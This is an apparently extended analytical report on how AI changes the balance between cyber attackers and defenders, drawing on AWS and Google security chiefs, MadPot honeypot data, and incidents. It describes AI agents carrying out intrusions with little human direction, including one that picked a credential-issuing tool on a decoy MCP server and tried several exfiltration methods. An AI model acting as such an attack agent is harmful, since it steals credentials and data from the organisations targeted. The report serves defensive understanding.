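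A company could therefore combine Schmidt's and Betz's approaches by letting agents take reversible actions immediately and requiring approval beforehand for the rest. Dickson similarly advised Greenlight's customers to keep a person involved in anything irreversible until the rules have proved reliable.

Betz's time limits also leave out how long it takes someone to notice a mistake. A person who spends a minute on each decision can check 60 an hour, and a large company's agents could make far more than that, so staff would have to check a sample or wait for someone to complain. An employee whose account an agent has wrongly blocked will probably complain within minutes, but if an agent dismisses a real attack as harmless, there may be no complaint until the attack has caused damage.

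## Does AI help attackers or defenders more, and have their judgements held up?

### Schmidt's view in June 2025

Schmidt answered this question most fully in *Amazon CSO Steve Schmidt*, an interview with the technology news site Runtime. It was published around 10 June 2025, judging by the newsletter that announced it, *Why AI agents aren't attacking your database (yet)*, which also covered OpenAI's cloud deal with Google and a ChatGPT outage that Tuesday.

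He said attackers used AI mainly for phishing emails and other scams that require sounding like a real person. AI also let people with little programming knowledge produce malicious code. But Amazon had not seen anyone name a target in plain English and have an AI system carry out a whole attack "with any sophistication". He called AI "an accelerant to existing techniques" and warned against treating it as magic.

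He also thought defenders were getting much more out of AI than attackers were, but said this might last only "for a brief period of time".

### AI-run attacks since then

His statement about complete attacks was soon out of date. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to look for targets, collect passwords and break into networks. The campaign may have affected 17 or more organisations in a month, some in healthcare and the emergency services. That November Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code for most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, while people made a few of the important decisions.

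ARTEX comes closest to what Schmidt said nobody had seen. It is free software for testing a network's security, but criminals and state-backed groups have adopted it too. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands. According to Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*, the FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that ARTEX needs very little human involvement once the user has set a goal. Arete was tracking about 4,100 internet addresses that might be running it.

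Amazon caught some of these agents in October and early November. CJ Moses, Amazon's CISO, reported that the agents had sent Amazon's decoy computers requests containing their working memory from real attacks. The attackers were presumably using the decoys as free language models. A model doesn't normally remember earlier requests, so an agent has to resend its working memory with each new one.

McCarthy and Ramati's *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (2026) described "explosive growth in successful agentic attacks" over a few weeks. It also reported that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had tried to use ARTEX against software suppliers. McCarthy and Ramati work for Wiz, Google's cloud security company, which sells protection against such attacks, but the FBI's warning is consistent with their findings.

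### More attacks, or better ones?

By December 2026, Schmidt was saying that AI lets Russia and China attack far more widely. "They're not necessarily getting better at what they do," he added, according to Knight.

One of Amazon's own cases fits this description. In early 2026 Moses reported that a Russian-speaking criminal had used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker moved on when they met stronger security and mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks, according to Carrier Management (2026). The case is only indirect evidence about Russia and China, whose own hackers are far more skilled.

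Betz drew a different distinction in November 2026, telling Zorz that cybercriminals commit fully to speed, while state spies often hold back because fast, noisy attacks set off alarms. He and Schmidt could both be right, since a spy agency might use AI to survey thousands of possible targets and then work slowly inside the few it cares about.

Amazon's decoys can't show whether state hackers are becoming more skilled. Schmidt told Runtime that these hackers choose carefully whom to attack, work quietly and save their best methods for the hardest targets. They have little reason to use those methods on a random computer that turns out to be a decoy, so Amazon would see them attacking more widely even if they were also becoming more skilled.

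### How MadPot works

MadPot is Amazon's worldwide network of tens of thousands of honeypots, decoy computers it puts on the internet to attract attackers. They look like ordinary web servers and databases, but no customer uses them, so anyone who connects is probably scanning the internet or looking for something to attack. Nima Sharifi Mehr, an AWS engineer, came up with the system, which has trapped state-backed groups such as Volt Typhoon and Sandworm, according to SecurityWeek's *AWS Using MadPot Decoy System to Disrupt APTs, Botnets*.

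Amazon records what the intruders do and takes apart the tools they leave behind. Betz said in an AWS podcast that if Amazon is then sure an address belongs to an attacker, a system called Sonaris stops it from connecting to anyone on AWS. If the evidence is mixed, he said, AWS may only alert customers through GuardDuty, its threat detection service.

On the re:Invent panel in December 2024, Betz said that in one year AWS had blocked more than 24 billion attempts to list customers' storage folders and 2.6 trillion attempts to find vulnerable services on its rented servers. One scanning program can send millions of requests, so these totals are a poor measure of how many break-ins AWS prevented.

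The blocking has to be quick because attackers keep changing addresses. Schmidt told the same audience that about 23% of the internet's addresses turn over in around three minutes, which is why he wanted software to block attackers without a person's approval. A week-old list would miss the attacker and might block someone else who now has the address.

MadPot's daily total has grown a great deal, but it counts all interactions, not just attacks. When AWS unveiled the system in 2023, it reported 100 million interactions a day, of which about 500,000 proved malicious, according to Futurum Group's *AWS MadPot Honeypot Thwarts Cyberattacks from Nation-State Actors*. Betz was still saying "more than 100 million" in December 2024. Six months later Schmidt told Runtime the total was about a billion, and by December 2026 it was about two billion, according to Antipov (2026), in *Профессия хакера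 тоже под угрозой автоматизации*. Attacks are unlikely to have risen tenfold in the six months between Betz's figure and Schmidt's. Betz may have been repeating an old number, or Amazon may have added decoys or changed what it counts.

### The 87-second figure

At re:Invent in December 2026, Schmidt said an attacker had recently set off one of Amazon's sensors after only 87 seconds, and that this "used to be hours at least", Knight reported. But at the same conference two years earlier, he had said attackers found a new honeypot in under 90 seconds and attacked it in under three minutes. If the 87-second and 90-second figures measured the same thing, the time had barely changed in those two years.

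The figures measure different things. The 87 seconds comes from a study of MadPot that AWS published on 3 December 2026, and is the fastest case among attacks aimed at AI software. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the study.

| Figure | Target | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, Schmidt in 2024 | Any new honeypot | Under 90 seconds |
| First attack, Schmidt in 2024 | Any new honeypot | Under 3 minutes |
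| Median first attack, 2024 | AI software | 19.5 hours |
| Median first attack, 2026 | AI software | 107 minutes |
| Fastest case, 2026 | AI software | 87 seconds |

Schmidt seems to have compared the fastest case in 2026 with a typical case from 2024. Comparing the two medians is fairer and still shows attackers arriving about 11 times sooner. That is a big change, but it applies only to AI software, which fewer companies were running in 2024.

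AWS was already giving the three-minute figure for honeypots in general in 2023, and Schmidt repeated it in 2025. He told Runtime that attackers had once taken a day or two. Most of that speedup must have come from ordinary automated programs, since it happened before AI agents could run attacks.

The study also counted attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software. They rose from 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, while attempts against other technologies rose by about 80%. These attacks targeted AI systems, but ordinary programs may have carried out most of them. Some of the rise could come from AWS setting up more decoys that imitate AI software.

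### A 94-step attack

One intruder in the study was probably an AI agent. AWS had disguised a honeypot as an MCP server, a program that gives AI agents access to outside tools. One of its fake tools handed out cloud credentials. The intruder asked what tools were available and picked that one 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions. It tested the credentials within ten seconds.

*AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026) reports that an AI agent in an AWS decoy system carried out 94 actions in 12 minutes and 42 seconds without a syntax error. It tried five ways of copying out the fake data, and Amy Herzog, the CISO of AWS, said at re:Invent that it switched methods as soon as one failed.

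AWS had only "moderate confidence" that the intruder was an autonomous agent. A person would need much longer to understand unfamiliar tools, and an ordinary script wouldn't know how to use them, but AWS acknowledged that a carefully written script could be just as fast. Antipov adds that the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the intruder changed tactics. A person might have been giving it new instructions during those pauses.

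If AWS is right, this was close to the kind of attack Schmidt had not seen in 2025. It also fits his later view that AI adds speed and scale more than skill, because the intruder got the credentials from the decoy and didn't have to defeat any real protection.

### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, Betz warned Google's customers about PHP2Shell, a pair of PHP flaws that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October, after word of the flaws had leaked. According to Moses, MadPot had recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before public disclosure. The attempt came through a commercial service that hides its users' addresses.

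It is less clear when Amazon understood what it had recorded. Knight writes that MadPot flagged the attempt four days early, but Moses's summary gives only the date of the attempt. If Amazon recognised it on 17 October, it could have started protecting customers before a fix existed. If it found the attempt in old records after the announcement, the discovery was useful mainly to investigators.

Even so, the record shows the value of a large network. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a much smaller set of honeypots, which received its first similar request about 16 hours before the fix. MadPot had also detected attempts in 2025 to use a flaw in Citrix's software before the flaw was public, according to AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days*.

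The number of attempted PHP2Shell attacks has been a poor guide to the harm done. Riley (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* that attempts reached the millions after the fixes came out. Far fewer seem to have succeeded. Some attacks had worked by late October, but there was no sign of mass break-ins, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Corvin (2026) then reported a serious breach in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*. Hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network with ties to the US government.

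AI helped the defenders first in this case. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The leak then gave attackers a chance to exploit the same flaws before websites had installed the fixes.

### How Amazon uses AI for defence

Schmidt told Runtime that AWS's security reviews before launch could add months to a project. Amazon trained language models on its past reviews, including the flaws that engineers found and the changes that fixed them. The models look for similar problems in new applications and flag them for a person to check. Schmidt said this helps newer staff find flaws that only an experienced engineer would have noticed. The models may still miss kinds of flaws that aren't in the past reviews.

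He and Betz also gave some before-and-after times for other work at Amazon:

- Piecing together what happened in a security incident used to take hours and now takes minutes, according to Schmidt.
- Schmidt also said that AI agents can write an attack signature, a pattern that lets software recognise the attack next time, in minutes. This used to take days, weeks or months.
- Betz said developers used to wait hours or days for an answer to a security question, and AI tools could now answer routine ones in seconds.

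None of these claims came with a measurement that an outsider could check. Schmidt said Amazon measures how long signatures take, but he gave no average or error rate. The error rate matters because a bad signature could block a company's own customers. In SiliconANGLE's *The cybersecurity workforce is shifting* (2025), he said people still check what the agents propose, and that he would give an agent more freedom on a test system than on a live website. MadPot's figures are more specific, but they describe what attackers do rather than how well Amazon's AI works.

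Schmidt was confident about AI-written code as well. He said Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer, would never suggest certain functions in the programming language C that are known to be unsafe but that human programmers still use. When Runtime asked whether a model might invent a new kind of insecure code, he replied, "It is statistically possible, sure." Amazon therefore had a person review the code before it went live, and fed the corrections back into training.

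He also expected that agents would "shortly" be able to fix some problems by themselves, within limits that people set. This prediction has held up well. By December 2026 AWS was extending Continuum, its autonomous security service, to live attacks, although staff still had to approve intrusive measures.

### Who is ahead?

Schmidt's claim that defenders were ahead is hard to test, because Amazon knows how well it uses AI but sees only some of what attackers do with it. Which side AI helps more probably depends on who is defending. Amazon can train models on years of its own reviews and block an attacker across its whole cloud. AI helped a criminal of limited skill break into those 600 FortiGate devices, whose owners had no such advantages.

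In April 2024 Schmidt predicted that small and medium-sized businesses would gain the most from AI because they can't afford large security teams (Jones, 2024, *Amazon’s security chief says he would be ‘astonished’*). That may still happen, but AI has also made it cheaper to attack them. Attackers' progress since mid-2025 is much better documented than defenders' progress, so his answer from that year is no longer reliable.

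### Betz's forecast and his ranking

Soon after he joined AWS in August 2023, Betz said generative AI was already improving security and that he expected this "to further accelerate over the next year", according to HITB's *Chris Betz*. About a year later, his AWS staff were using it to summarise incidents at shift handovers. In July 2026 he told Poireault that he couldn't think of anyone in Google Cloud's CISO teams who didn't use AI for a significant part of their work. He was right that its use would grow quickly, but he gave no figures to show how much safer it had made either company.

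He also told Poireault that the security expert matters most in an AI-powered defence, followed by the harness and then the model. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, information and instructions. He said a weaker model with a good harness and a good expert beats the best model without them. He recommended using several models, because each has different strengths and even the same model can give different answers to the same problem.

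Betz offered no experiment to support this order, but the attacks fit it fairly well. The FortiGate hackers had commercial AI models but little expertise, and they failed against stronger defences. ARTEX, which spread among attackers, is essentially a harness, not a new model. But Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models because of what they can do, which would make little sense if the model hardly mattered.

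### AI and security jobs

Schmidt told Jones in April 2024 that he "would be astonished if AI drives layoffs in the security industry." He pointed to a shortage of skilled people, which the training organisation ISC2 put at 4 million worldwide, and said other security chiefs had told him they wouldn't cut staff because of AI.

There has been at least one counterexample. In May 2025 the security company CrowdStrike announced that it would cut about 500 jobs, or 5% of its staff. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, gave AI as a reason, telling employees that it "flattens our hiring curve". Not all of those people were necessarily security engineers, and one company isn't enough to show a trend. But Schmidt had spoken of the whole industry, and CrowdStrike is one of its leading companies.

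The danger may be greater for people trying to enter the profession. Unal Tatar, a cybersecurity professor at the State University of New York at Albany, agreed with Schmidt in 2024 that large layoffs were unlikely in the short term, but told Jones that AI could take over work that new graduates usually do. Betz said in 2026 that AI agents change the junior analyst's job without replacing the analyst, but a company could keep all its current analysts and still hire fewer new ones.
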